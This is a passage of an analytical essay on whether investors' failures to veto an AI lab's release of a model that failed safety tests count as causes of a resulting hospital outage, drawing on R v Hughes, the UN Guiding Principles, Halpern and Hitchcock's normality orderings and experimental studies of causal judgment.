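An investigator who finds that an investor broke a rule still has to show that the rule had something to do with the harm. In the UK Supreme Court case *R v Hughes* (2013), Hughes was driving his family home in a camper van, carefully and within the speed limit, when a driver who had taken heroin veered across the road, hit the van and died. Hughes had no insurance or full license, so prosecutors charged him with causing the man's death by driving without them, arguing that he shouldn't have been on the road at all.

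The court held that Hughes hadn't caused the death, even though the collision would not have happened if he had stayed at home. The other driver might just as easily have hit a tree, and nobody would then have blamed the person who planted it. Hughes could be a cause only if something wrong with his driving had contributed more than minimally to the death. The court gave the example of someone driving at 34 miles per hour in a 30 zone who could have stopped in time at 30.

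Suppose Fund A bought its stake without filing a form that a financial regulator required. If it had obeyed the rule by not investing, another investor might have held the veto and used it, so the outage may have depended on the breach. But filing forms is not the normal way to prevent hospital outages, and the fund's breach resembles Hughes's lack of insurance. If reading safety reports on time would have led the fund to refuse consent, missing a contractual deadline for reading them would be more like speeding.

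Simester would have decided *Hughes* the other way. The moving van supplied some of the energy in the crash, so he counts driving it as a direct cause of the death and thinks any complaint about the offense should go to Parliament, which created it. This disagreement doesn't affect the case of a silent investor, who supplies no energy. Simester also requires a duty before holding anyone responsible for an omission.

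### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

The most developed international standard for investors is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not binding law, but businesses should respect human rights under them, and a hospital outage that keeps patients from treatment affects the right to health. What a business should do depends on its connection to the harm.

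| Connection | Meaning | What the business should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own conduct brings about the harm | Stop, and help put the harm right | The lab releases the model |
| Contributing | Its own conduct helps or encourages another party to do harm | Stop contributing, use its influence on the other party, and help put the harm right | An investor presses the lab to skip a safety test |
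| Directly linked | A business it deals with does harm connected to its operations, products or services, and it hasn't contributed | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm | An investor holds shares in the lab |

Investors once had some room to argue that a small shareholding did not connect them to a company's harms. *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors* (2013), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, discusses two cases under these guidelines, which were issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). One involved APG, a Dutch pension investor, and the other Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, both minority shareholders in a company that faced human rights complaints. Later OECD guidance confirmed that a minority shareholding can directly link an investor to harm, and added that an investor with significant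 control over management may be contributing to it.

Two campaign groups asked the UN human rights office about banks that hold shares only on behalf of clients. The office replied in 2021 that buying and holding a company's shares is a "business relationship" with that company, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN Human Rights Office confirms banks have human rights responsibilities*. A note by the law firm Linklaters, *Nominee shareholders responsible for human rights impacts of investees says UN*, concludes that such a bank is directly linked to any harm the company causes or contributes to.

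The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Investors, environmental, social and governance approaches and human rights* (2024) applies the Principles to institutional investors, including pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and venture capital funds. It expects them to consider human rights when they choose investments, talk to companies and vote. It doesn't cover individual savers like D. It also rejects the common excuse that fiduciary duty forbids a fund to spend effort on anything that doesn't raise its clients' short-term returns. The Working Group calls this a misinterpretation, partly because harm to people often becomes a financial risk.

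The terms on this scale have different meanings in the philosophy of causation. An investor that is only "directly linked" has neither caused the harm nor contributed to it in the UN's sense. But under the Principles it is still expected to use its influence, and that expectation is a standard. If Company C could have stopped the release by threatening to withhold computing, and was expected to try under the Principles, its inaction could count as a cause on McGrath's proposal. A finding of direct linkage therefore can't settle whether an investor was a cause, but it can establish the duty that a finding of causation requires.

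Fund A is harder to classify. The official commentary on the Principles counts omissions as well as actions among a business's activities, so knowingly letting an unsafe model through might be contributing to the harm. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank can move from being linked to a harm to contributing to it if it knows about a continuing problem and, over time, does nothing reasonable about it. Under that advice, missing one chance to refuse consent may not count as contributing, but ignoring five failed tests in a row probably would.

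### If investors hardly ever object

Fund A could point out that investors almost never block a release. Its silence was normal in that sense, and judging the fund by a clause that nobody follows may seem arbitrary.

A veto is meant for rare occasions, so the useful figure is how often investors object after a failed safety test. Suppose investors with vetoes consented to 199 of the last 200 releases. Their record is perfect if the one model they blocked was the only one that had failed its test.

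Under McGrath's proposal, custom doesn't excuse the breach of a duty, even if investors almost never fulfill it. One reason to accept this is that people write duties down largely to change what would otherwise happen. If common practice could cancel a duty, investors could escape their duties by all ignoring them. The UN Working Group found that most investors needed to do significantly better at meeting their human rights responsibilities, which would be a strange finding if usual practice set the standard. The three officers in *Tindall* said they had never received training for accidents on single-carriageway roads, but their disciplinary tribunal still found them guilty of misconduct.

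The fund has a better argument if the parties had abandoned the clause. People can release others from duties owed to them. Babcock cites a Kentucky case in which a wife asked to give birth without a doctor, and the appeal court found no good reason for a jury to convict her husband of failing to call one in time. If the founders had written to Fund A agreeing that its consent was now a formality, they would have released it from the duty, at least to them. Years without complaint are weaker evidence of a release, especially if nobody outside the fund knew that it had stopped reading the test results.

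The investigator should record the clause as the standard used, with its date and any amendments, and explain that it stated what the fund had to do after a failed test, while the custom showed only what investors tended to do. If the agreement gave the fund a power with no duty or purpose, and no other source supplies one, usual practice may be the only standard left. If so, the fund's silence was normal and should not count as a cause.

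### If everyone has a duty to prevent catastrophe

If everyone with the means has a moral duty to prevent catastrophes, E is again a cause on McGrath's account, and so is everyone else who could have bought the lab.

A lawyer could reply that the common law recognizes no such duty. Some American states do have "Good Samaritan" statutes, which require people to help strangers in danger or report certain crimes, but these duties are much less demanding than a duty to buy a company. The UN Guiding Principles don't apply to E either, because E has no business relationship with the lab. These are good reasons for a court to leave E out, but they don't show that E had no moral duty, since legal duties are often less demanding than moral ones.

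Babcock offers a more general reason for treating E differently. He argues that the criminal law should punish an omission only if the person had earlier done something without which the harm would not have happened. Parents meet this test because they brought the child into their home, the gatekeeper because he or she took the job, and Fund A because it invested in the lab and accepted a veto. The test excludes E, which did nothing, but it includes too many others, such as the power company that supplied electricity the lab depended on. It might also exclude Fund A, if another investor would have invested the same money on the same terms. An earlier act is therefore useful evidence that someone took on a role, but a poor substitute for establishing the duty itself.

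A distinction in continental European law fits the problem better. Babcock notes that the law separates the offense of failing to help in an emergency from crimes in which a court treats someone who failed to prevent a harm as if they had brought it about. A stranger who walks past an injured man can be guilty of not helping him without being guilty of his death. E could similarly be at fault for doing too little about dangerous AI without being a cause of this outage.

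To use that distinction, the investigator has to depart from McGrath and consider only role duties, not duties that everyone shares. Bebb's argument supports this change, because the purpose of norms is to select among the things an outcome depended on, and a duty that applies to everyone who could have prevented the outcome doesn't distinguish between them.

Easy rescues have to be an exception, such as when E learns of the failed test and could simply make a phone call. If twenty adults on a beach watch a child drown in shallow water, it isn't absurd to say that each of them let her die, and none is excused because the other nineteen had the same duty. They knew about the child and could have saved her with almost no effort. Buying the lab, by contrast, would have cost a fortune, and E may never have heard of the model.

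In assessing E's failure to buy the lab, the investigator should write that E had no role duty. They should add that they considered the general duty to prevent catastrophe but did not use it, because it would apply equally to everyone able to buy the lab and so can't explain why the report names E. A reader who thinks billionaires have a duty to buy dangerous labs can then see where they disagree with the report.

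### If an investor gives up its votes

Suppose the lab offered Company C ordinary shares and C asked for non-voting ones. If duties come only from formal rights, C can avoid being a cause just by declining the right to vote. Worse, cautious investors would learn to refuse any right connected with safety, and fewer people would be able to stop a lab.

An investor that has given up its votes and has no other influence can't prevent a release, so its silence should not be called a cause. It may also have had a legitimate reason for giving them up, such as satisfying a competition regulator. But C gave up little influence. Its 15% of the votes would not normally have been enough to replace the board, and it kept its computing contract.

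The UN's approach is harder to avoid because it starts from the business relationship and then turns to the influence the business has. When BankTrack and other campaign groups asked about banks holding shares for clients, the UN human rights office rejected the idea of exempting some financial services. According to BankTrack, the office warned that exemptions could encourage banks to structure deals to escape scrutiny. A bank holding shares for a client isn't in the same position as a company that declines votes, but the same reasoning applies. Holding 15% of the lab is a business relationship whether or not the shares carry votes, and so is supplying its computers.

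C could answer that a non-binding standard shouldn't make a supplier responsible for supervising its customers, and that cutting off a customer is drastic. This objection is fair if C knew only that the lab was training large models, but less convincing if C knew that this model had failed its safety test. Even then, under the Principles, a business should use the influence it has, which might mean warning the lab before threatening to cut it off. The investigator would have to show that a warning would have worked, or that C should have gone further if the warning failed.

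It also matters when an investor gives up its powers. Babcock suggests that a ship's captain might escape the usual duty of rescue by announcing, before anyone boards, that the crew will leave people who fall overboard to drown. Passengers can then choose another ship. Likewise, an investor that openly declines votes at the start gives founders and other investors a chance to find someone else to oversee releases. An investor that quietly gives up a veto after others have come to rely on it denies them that chance, and is more like the fund that secretly stopped reading safety reports. The relevant omission may then be its failure to keep the veto or to warn others that it had given it up.

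For C, the investigator should write down the standard from the UN Guiding Principles that a business should use its influence over a company whose harm is linked to its own business. The act is warning the lab and, if that failed, threatening to withhold computing. The investigator should record that the standard applies to this release because C knew about the failed test, and that the missing votes made no difference because C's influence never came from them. If C hadn't known about the test and had no reason to ask, the investigator should leave the "standard" entry blank, as for any other supplier.

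## Ranking investors as more or less of a cause

Suppose the investigator finds that Fund A had agreed to refuse consent to any model that failed its safety test. Company C also knew about the failed test, but only the non-binding UN Guiding Principles called on it to use its influence. On McGrath's proposal, both omissions are causes of the hospital outage, and neither is more of a cause than the other. That seems too coarse, since only A broke a binding agreement. Halpern and Hitchcock offer a method that can rank the two omissions.

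The method builds on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's observation that when people imagine how an event might have been avoided, they tend to change something exceptional rather than something routine. In Halpern's example, a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual, but bad traffic gets him home at 6:10 instead of 6:00. Leaving at 5:20 might also have got him home on time, yet people say the traffic caused him to be late.

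### How the ordering works

A structural model describes one possible situation for each way of setting its variables. In one of them, Fund A refuses consent, everyone else stays silent, and the hospital network keeps running. Halpern and Hitchcock add a normality ordering, which specifies when one situation is at least as normal as another. Some pairs may be unranked, which is different from being equally normal.

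To build an ordering, the investigator chooses a typical value for each variable. Fund A's typical value is refusing consent after a failed test, because the investigator has already established the duty. One situation is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each situation is more typical in some respect, the two are usually not comparable. Five parties with two choices each give 32 combinations. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) shows that, in simple cases, the equations and a few judgments about individual variables are enough, so the investigator doesn't have to rank every combination by hand.

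The investigator can then test each omission:

1. Find a situation in which the party acts and the harm doesn't happen, making any other changes that the Halpern–Pearl definition allows. Halpern and Hitchcock call this situation a witness.
2. Compare the witness with what actually happened. The omission is a cause only if it has a witness at least as normal as the actual situation.
3. If the omission has several such witnesses, keep the most normal one.
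4. Rank the causes by how normal their best witnesses are.

The ordering affects which dependences count as causes, but not what depends on what. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a lit match is a cause of a fire and the oxygen around it isn't, because a room without oxygen is less normal than a room on fire. But in a laboratory chamber that scientists normally keep free of oxygen, the presence of oxygen can be a cause too.

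### The ranking of A to E

As before, Company C was the lab's only computing supplier, the owners would have sold to E, and no director objected. Suppose also that each director had a duty to object to a model that failed its test, and that Fund B normally left its director alone.

| Party | Situation that shows the dependence | Compared with what happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | A refuses consent | More normal, because A keeps its agreement | Cause, ranked first |
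| Company C | C threatens to withhold computing | More normal, because C uses its influence as the UN principles expect | Cause, ranked second |
| Fund B | B urges its director to object, and three other directors object too | Not comparable, because the directors do their duty but B departs from its usual practice | Not a cause |
| Saver D | D writes, and the board gives way to a small saver's letter | Less normal | Not a cause |
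| Billionaire E | E offers to buy the lab | Less normal | Not a cause |

The situations for A, C, D and E would each be more normal if up to three directors also objected. D and E still wouldn't be causes, because each would be doing something nobody expected of them. A's and C's situations would become more normal by the same amount.

The ordering removes the earlier formula's least plausible result, Saver D's score of 1/2. We can still imagine a board that obeys small savers, but that situation is too abnormal to make D's silence a cause. Fund B's result is less secure, because if B usually briefed its director before important votes, its witness would be more normal than what happened, and its silence would be a cause.

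The basic rule can't rank A above C, because A's witness corrects A's failure and leaves C's in place, while C's witness does the reverse. Halpern and Hitchcock face the same difficulty with Anne, who negligently spills gasoline, and Bob, who throws a cigarette into it. They solve it by ranking the faults. If Bob merely failed to notice the gasoline, they treat his carelessness as the smaller fault. The situation where only his fault remains is then more normal, so Anne ranks first. If Bob wanted to start a fire, he ranks first. By the same reasoning, A ranks above C because breaking a binding agreement is worse than ignoring a non-binding standard.

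Anne drops to second place when Bob turns malicious, although she did the same thing in both cases. Fund A could likewise drop if it emerged that C had wanted the hospital network to fail, even though A's silence would be no better than before. An investigator should therefore treat "more of a cause" as a comparison between particular parties. The ordering contains no numbers, so it doesn't determine anyone's share of the damages. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) do propose a numerical measure of causal strength, using probabilistic sampling.

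A cause also ranks lower when it depended on a larger number of unusual conditions to produce the harm. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's stories, a match ignites rum aboard a ship, the ship burns, its insurer suffers a large loss, and an unstable executive at the insurer kills himself. The match led to his death only because there was rum nearby, more flammable material near the rum, a policy with that insurer and an unstable executive. The insurer's loss depended only on the last of these conditions, so it ranks higher as a cause of his death. Suppose a patient died because the hospitals had left their network unprotected and had also thrown away their paper records. Fund A's silence depended on both conditions to lead to her death, but the outage depended only on the missing records, so the outage would rank higher.

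### An ordering for every theory

Halpern and Hitchcock show that their method can reproduce the main philosophical views of omissions. In their example, a homeowner is away in hot weather, a neighbor doesn't water the flowers, and the flowers die. Either cooler weather or watering would have saved them. The views differ in how they rank these two possibilities against what happened.

| View | Ordering that reproduces it |
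|---|---|
| No omissions are causes (Beebee, Moore) | Cooler weather is more normal than what happened, which is more normal than the neighbor watering |
| All such omissions are causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | Cooler weather and the neighbor watering are about equally normal, and at least as normal as what happened |
| Omissions are secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | Cooler weather is more normal than the neighbor watering, which is at least as normal as what happened |
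| It depends on norms (McGrath) | The neighbor watering is at least as normal as what happened only if there was a duty or expectation that she would |

This flexibility is a weakness for an investigator who needs the method to show who is right. Someone who thinks Fund A caused nothing can choose an ordering that always treats inaction as normal, and the formal test will give that result. Likewise, A ranks first among A to E only because the ordering used there includes A's duty.

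The reconstruction may also misrepresent some of the people it covers. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, doubts that Moore thinks inaction is generally more normal than action. People breathe more often than they don't, and both law and morality require them to help someone in danger. Moore and Beebee's views of what causation is lead them to deny that omissions are causes, and they could keep denying it even if everyone always watered their neighbors' flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves note that it can be hard to tell an omission from an act. If an action hero survives poison gas by holding her breath, it isn't clear whether she acted or failed to act.

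The method is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Fischer discusses a dispute over whether sea rescue missions near Libya contributed to a rise in migrant deaths between 2015 and 2016. Frontex, the European border agency, reported that the missions encouraged riskier crossings. Fischer reads the critics as disputing Frontex's account of what depended on what, so agreeing about norms wouldn't settle the dispute. Fund A and the hospitals, by contrast, might agree that a refusal would have stopped the release but disagree about whether A had to refuse. They would then need to look at the investors' agreement, since more evidence about the model's failure wouldn't help.

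### Does naming the veto-holder show where to act?

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that letting norms affect judgments about causes helps people find good places to intervene. A student who fails a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before. Both statements are true, but only the second is useful to her before the next test. The equations include every way of preventing a harm, and calling something a cause picks out a way worth considering.

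Their argument varies with the kind of norm:

- **Statistical norms.** A reviewer rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times a page. The paper would have survived with a different reviewer or with almost no "ands". Finding a different reviewer is the better strategy, because few other reviewers will share this one's dislike.
- **Moral norms.** A professor takes a pen that only administrative assistants may take, an assistant takes another, and the receptionist has none left for an urgent message. Stopping either of them would have helped, but it is better to stop the professor than to inconvenience the assistant, who did nothing wrong.
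- **Norms of proper functioning.** Lauren's job is to oil a factory's machines, and Jane's isn't. Lauren forgets and a machine breaks down. Sending Jane to do it next time might leave Jane's own work undone, and the two would have to check with each other before every oiling.

People's judgments about the factory fit this account. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average of 3.34 to the claim that Lauren caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the same claim about Jane.

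By this argument, intervening on Fund A is clearly better than intervening on Billionaire E. If A starts reading the test results and refusing consent when a model fails, the change will help with every later release. If E bought the lab, that would stop this model, but another billionaire would have to buy the next unsafe lab. The purchase might also create new problems, such as leaving a safety decision to someone who knows nothing about AI.

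But Fund A may not be the best place to intervene. Hitchcock and Knobe contrast their account with that of the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in which the cause of a harm is whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. An engineer might have been able to add a software check that blocked any model with a failed test. That would be cheaper than relying on Fund A, and probably safer if A makes money from every release. Hitchcock and Knobe accept that ordinary causal judgments don't always identify the best intervention, and claim only that they generally point toward good ones.

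If Fund A has approved every model for years, giving the veto to someone else may work better than reminding A of its duty. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbor who agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. They suspect people would call her less of a cause, because they would hold the homeowner partly responsible for choosing her. For the same reason, the founders who gave a safety veto to a fund with A's record may belong in the investigator's report.

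The best place to act next time can also differ from what caused the harm last time. If Fund A had shut down a month after the outage, nobody could now change its behavior, but its silence would still have been a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe can accept this, because they claim only that people have good reason to use a concept of cause that usually picks out things we should change. An investigator should therefore make recommendations separately from findings about causes, and shouldn't infer from "A was a cause" that A must fix the problem.

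In *Norms in Actual Causation*, McDonald questions whether the concept of actual causation needs a purpose. People may have the concept because of how they learn about causes, which often involves watching a single event and noticing that one thing happened right after another in the same place. If so, the concept's usefulness gives us less reason to build norms into causation itself.

### Bias or a badly chosen model

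The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2017 that causal models should do without a normality ordering. As Fischer explains, they think a well-chosen model already gives the right answer about the gardener and the Queen, because it includes only possibilities that we take seriously. Nobody takes seriously the idea of the Queen arriving with a watering can, so she shouldn't have a variable in the model, and without one she can't be a cause. They also object that normality covers several conflicting standards, which makes it close to a "free parameter" that theorists can set to get the result they want. If people still favor rule-breakers when they name causes, Blanchard and Schaffer attribute this to bias in applying a concept that has nothing to do with norms.

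Fischer replies that deciding which possibilities are serious brings normality back in. Someone who believed that the Queen was in charge of the flowers would include her and leave out the gardener, so their odd opinion would affect the model as well as the verdict. Similarly, an investigator who regarded vetoes as a formality might leave A's veto out of the model, and readers would never learn that the outage had depended on it. If the veto stays in and the investigator's opinion goes into the ordering, readers can see the opinion and reject it. Blanchard and Schaffer's rule also would not exclude E if E had come within a day of buying the lab, since that is a serious possibility.

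Hitchcock and Knobe tested one version of the bias explanation, in which people call someone a cause because they want to blame them. In their story, a hospital can give a patient a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign. The pharmacist signs properly, the doctor signs in breach of hospital policy, and the patient recovers with no ill effects. Nobody is to blame for a recovery, but participants still rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause than the pharmacist's, with averages of 3.9 and 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. This is good evidence that blame isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't exclude other biases. Even the doctor's average was just below the middle of the scale.

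The complaint about a free parameter is harder to answer. Halpern and Hitchcock say that the choice of ordering is open to rational criticism, so a lawyer who relied on one would have to argue for it. But in an earlier paper, *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), they admit that adding defaults makes the problem of justifying a model "even more acute". It is safest to fix the typical values before working out the ranking, because an investigator who first decides that A should rank first can always find an ordering that ranks it first.

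McDonald suggests a way to keep the method without making causation itself depend on norms. On this view, which McDonald calls causal relativism, one thing causes another only relative to a range of possibilities. A's silence is a cause relative to a range that includes A refusing consent, and E's inaction is a cause relative to a range that includes E buying the lab. Both relations are equally real, and norms affect only which range people have in mind when they speak. An investigator can accept this and still rank A first, as long as they state in the report which possibilities they considered.

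A list of dependences that ignores norms is also worth keeping. *Causal selection and egalitarianism* points out that a court may need to establish what harm followed from a defendant's negligence before deciding whether the defendant is liable. The structural equations supply that list, so the investigator should publish them alongside the ranking.

### A board vote that divides the two measures

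The ranking can differ completely from the earlier score of 1/(k + 1). On another lab's board, either the founder's director alone or four of the other six directors can block a release by objecting. The founder's director owns shares in a rival, and under the board's code of conduct, directors with a conflict of interest should stay silent. Her objection would still be valid, but she follows the code. The model failed its safety test, so the other six have a duty to object, but none of them does.

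| Director | Other changes needed (k) | 1/(k + 1) | Best witness compared with what happened | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's director | 0 | 1 | Not at least as normal, because she breaks the code | Not a cause |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 1/4 | More normal, because four directors do their duty | Cause, tied with the other five |

The score gives the one director who followed the rules four times as much responsibility as any of the six who broke them. It depends on how many other things would have had to change for a director to stop the release, and she could have stopped it by herself. The ranking depends on what kind of changes they were. It is more useful to an investigator who wants to know whose failure led to the release, while the score is more useful to a campaigner who had time to persuade only one director. Halpern and Hitchcock call the two measures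 "quite different in spirit", and they leave Livengood's puzzles about voting for later work.

But the ranking can't separate the six. Suppose one of them was the safety director, whose failure to object was much worse than the others'. She could have blocked the release only with three colleagues, and the most normal situation in which that happens is also the best witness for each of those colleagues. They therefore tie with her in the ranking, and each of them also scores 1/4. To distinguish her, the investigator should look at something else she didn't do, such as warn the board before the meeting. If a warning would have led four directors to object, the release depended on her failure to warn the board, and that omission scores 1.

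## How people judge failures to act, and where they go wrong

McGrath, Lewis and Beebee all appeal to what people would say about a neglected plant, but they rely mostly on their own intuitions. Researchers have since asked people directly. An investigator needs these results because anyone who reads a report on the hospital outage, including a court, will bring ordinary habits of judgment to it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense.

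### A rope and two drivers

The first results gave little support to the view that omissions are causes. Machery and Livengood (2007), in *The Folk Probably Don’t Think What You Think They Think*, described Susan, who climbs a rope to the rafters in gym class, and asked whether the rope's not breaking caused her to get there. Average agreement was 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the rope was old and Susan worried that it would snap, the average was 3.06, which was not significantly different.

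In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues tested whether breaking a rule affects how people judge causation. In their example, two drivers approach an intersection, Greta with a green light and Rachel with a red one that she hasn't noticed. Neither stops, and they collide. The researchers asked 587 people whether one driver's conduct was "one of the causes". Agreement averaged 5.96 for Rachel and 3.30 for Greta, although either driver could have prevented the collision by stopping.

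Lewis could say that people reject the statement about Greta because it is unhelpful, even though it is true. To encourage them to accept it, the researchers told some participants that the collision had many causes and would not have happened if Greta had acted differently, but this made no difference. In another experiment, a physics student in the story said that Greta's driving was also a cause "considering the physics of the situation". Agreement about Greta then averaged 4.62, just above the midpoint, compared with 5.71 for Rachel. Even in the first experiment, about 38% agreed at least slightly that Greta was a cause. So a sizable minority use the word roughly as Lewis does, and others may do so if given a reason. An engineer and a lawyer could therefore read the same report on the outage and disagree about whether Billionaire E was a cause.

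Participants also treated omissions much like acts. In a version with 197 people, agreement that Rachel was a cause averaged 6.08 when the statement mentioned her turning left and 5.98 when it mentioned her not braking. But *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) describes a general tendency to judge actions as more causal than inactions. A driver who doesn't brake is still driving, whereas Fund A did nothing to the hospitals. People will therefore probably see the fund's silence as less of a cause than the lab's release of the model.

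### The backup worker and the backup veto

Henne and colleagues tested McGrath's proposal more directly by changing what someone was supposed to do while keeping the outcome equally dependent on whether he did it. In an invented game called Bash Ball, players called Bashers throw balls at the other team's Runners. Zach doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where the opposing Basher is, and Harmon gets hit and has to leave the game. When the rules let Zach speak, 21 of 29 people (72%) said his silence caused Harmon to go out. When the rules forbade it, 7 of 29 (24%) said so. Some people may have taken the ban to mean that Zach had no real chance to speak, so the comparison may not fully isolate the effect of the rule.

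Their second experiment is closer to an investor's position. As in Hitchcock and Knobe's factory story, a machine breaks down because neither Janet, whose job is to oil it, nor her coworker Kate does so. For some participants Kate was the assigned backup, and for others she had no such job.

| Kate's position | Called Janet's omission a cause | Called Kate's omission a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned backup (37 people) | 95% | 92% |
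| Not expected to oil it (28 people) | 96% | 21% |

Suppose the lab's safety committee is responsible for stopping any model that fails its test, and Fund A holds a veto in case the committee doesn't. Fund A is the backup, like Kate. The results suggest that people would call both failures causes, and that the committee's failure would do little to excuse the fund. If the fund could have stopped the release but nobody had made it the backup, most people would probably not call its inaction a cause.

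The parallel fails in three ways. Oiling the machine would have kept it running, but the lab's board might have overridden a veto. Kate was explicitly the backup, while the purpose of a veto may not be written into the contract. And the machine broke down by itself, whereas the lab's directors decided to release the model.

A deliberate act by someone else may make a missing safeguard seem less important. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* gives the example of Mike, who knocks over a bottle, and Peter, who stops Jack from catching it. Most people would call Mike more of a cause of the spill than Peter, although the spill depended on both. An investor that talked Fund A out of using its veto would be in Peter's position, and people might give that investor too little attention because the lab released the model.

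Another experiment by Henne and colleagues is relevant to investors who can block a release only by acting together. Scott and Frederick each take a dollar, without permission, from a jar that holds two, and Kathy then can't buy milk. In one version she needs one dollar, so she could have bought the milk if either man had left his. In the other she needs two, so both men would have had to leave theirs. The 121 participants gave the men higher causal ratings when Kathy needed two dollars, averaging 6.07 for Scott and 6.19 for Frederick on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.14 for each when she needed one.

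That is the opposite of what the dependence test suggests. If people judge silence the same way, they would count investors X and Y, who shared a joint veto, as causes of the release even though neither could have stopped it alone. The original Halpern–Pearl definition gives the same result, while McGrath's proposal counts neither investor as a cause. But Scott and Frederick took money, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how people judge those who did nothing.

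### Is it a mistake to call an omission a cause?

People sometimes give the survey answers they think the researcher wants to hear. To avoid this, Henne and colleagues gave 136 people a longer version of the machine story, with a sentence stating that Kate's not putting in oil "allowed" the machine to break down. Participants later had to fill in the missing verb from memory. When Kate was the backup, 51 of 72 (71%) wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 31 of 64 (48%) when she wasn't.

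Participants are unlikely to have produced this difference by guessing the researchers' aims, so the test supports the main finding. But the difference is much smaller than the one between 92% and 21%. Nearly half the participants remembered "caused" even when Kate had no duty, perhaps because it is the more familiar verb for describing a breakdown.

The researchers also tested Beebee's claim that people who call omissions causes are confusing causing with explaining. They reasoned that more reflective people should make this mistake less often, so they gave 148 economics students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They then asked one group a causal question, whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and another group an explanatory question, whether the machine broke down because of her omission. On a scale from 1 to 14, answers averaged 10.73 for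 the causal question and 10.63 for the explanatory one. Students who did well on the puzzles were no less likely to call the omission a cause.

Henne and colleagues say the result "does not bode well" for Beebee, though they accept that a failure to find a difference can't refute her. The result is weaker evidence than they suggest. People answered both questions in the same way, which is what we would expect if they confuse causing with explaining. Someone can also be good at number puzzles without noticing a distinction that philosophers still argue about.

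### Imagining the missing act

To judge an omission, people have to imagine the act that didn't happen, and there may be many ways that act could have been done. *Marbles in Inaction*, by Stephan, Willemsen and Gerstenberg, opens with the example of Billy, who drives past an injured motorist. If he had stopped, he might have saved the man or panicked and been no help. The psychologists propose that people imagine a range of possibilities and call the omission a cause to the extent that the outcome would have changed.

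They tested this with animations in which marble B rolls toward a small gate and marble A stays still. Their model predicts how strongly people will agree that B went through, or missed, because A didn't hit it:

1. Keep everything else in the scene as it was.
2. Vary when A starts to move, in which direction and how fast.
3. Discard the runs in which A doesn't hit B.
4. Work out the share of the remaining runs in which B's result changes.

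Without further information, about half the imagined collisions would have knocked B off course when it went through the gate, but few would have sent it through when it missed. The 476 participants likewise rated A's inaction as more of a cause when B went through. Ratings rose when participants read that A belonged to a player who wanted to block or help B, because people then imagined a well-aimed shot. Across the six versions, the model's predictions had a 0.97 correlation with people's average causal ratings.

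A second experiment, with 65 people, replaced marble A with a wall that could stand in only two places, so participants did not have to guess what would have happened if it had moved. Average ratings were about 88 and 89 out of 100. A fund's refusal of consent is like the wall because it can happen in only one way, whereas a fund could use its influence over the lab in many ways, as marble A could have moved in many. People will judge Company C more consistently if the investigator names a particular act, such as a letter sent before the release that threatens to withhold computing.

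The model also offers an account of how norms affect judgment. Willemsen had already suggested that our concept of causation depends on what we expect, since we expect Billy, but not the Queen, to stop at the crash. In German and Polish, the everyday word for an omission applies if a friend fails to turn up at a café, but not if a stranger does. Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*, propose that expectations determine which alternatives people imagine. The surer people are that the outcome would have been different, the more they judge the omission to be a cause.

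In *Omissions, Causation, and Modality*, Henne (2019) came to doubt that his earlier experiments had shown that norms directly affect people's causal judgments. He suggests that a norm makes an alternative to what happened seem relevant, and that its effect may shrink if people consider that alternative anyway. A report with three pages on how Billionaire E nearly bought the lab might therefore persuade readers that E was a cause of the harm, even if E had no duty to buy it.

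Expectations can also make an investigator too confident that acting would have prevented the harm. One who knows that Fund A was supposed to guard against unsafe releases will easily imagine it refusing firmly and stopping the release. But Fund A's duty isn't evidence that the board would have accepted a refusal, so the investigator needs separate evidence for that.

### Norms, blame or responsibility

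Researchers disagree about why people tend to name rule-breakers as causes. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) sets out the main explanations, which make different predictions about cases where the broken rule has nothing to do with the harm.

| Explanation | Why a rule-breaker seems more of a cause | Should an irrelevant rule matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Norms guide causal judgment | People imagine the rule-breaker obeying, and see that the harm would not have happened | No |
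| Blame distorts causal judgment | People want to blame the rule-breaker, so they exaggerate that person's part | Yes |
| "Cause" partly means "is responsible" | People are saying who is responsible for the harm | No |

A fourth view holds that "cause" is ambiguous, and that people sometimes take a question about causes as a question about who should be held responsible for the harm. This view is hard to test because it fits almost any result.

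The psychologist Mark Alicke made an early case in 1992 that blame affects people's judgments about causes. In his story, a speeding driver crashes on the way home to hide something from his parents. People called him more of a cause of the crash if he was hiding cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present for them. The philosopher Justin Sytsma later found that people also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which is relevant to who was responsible for the crash.

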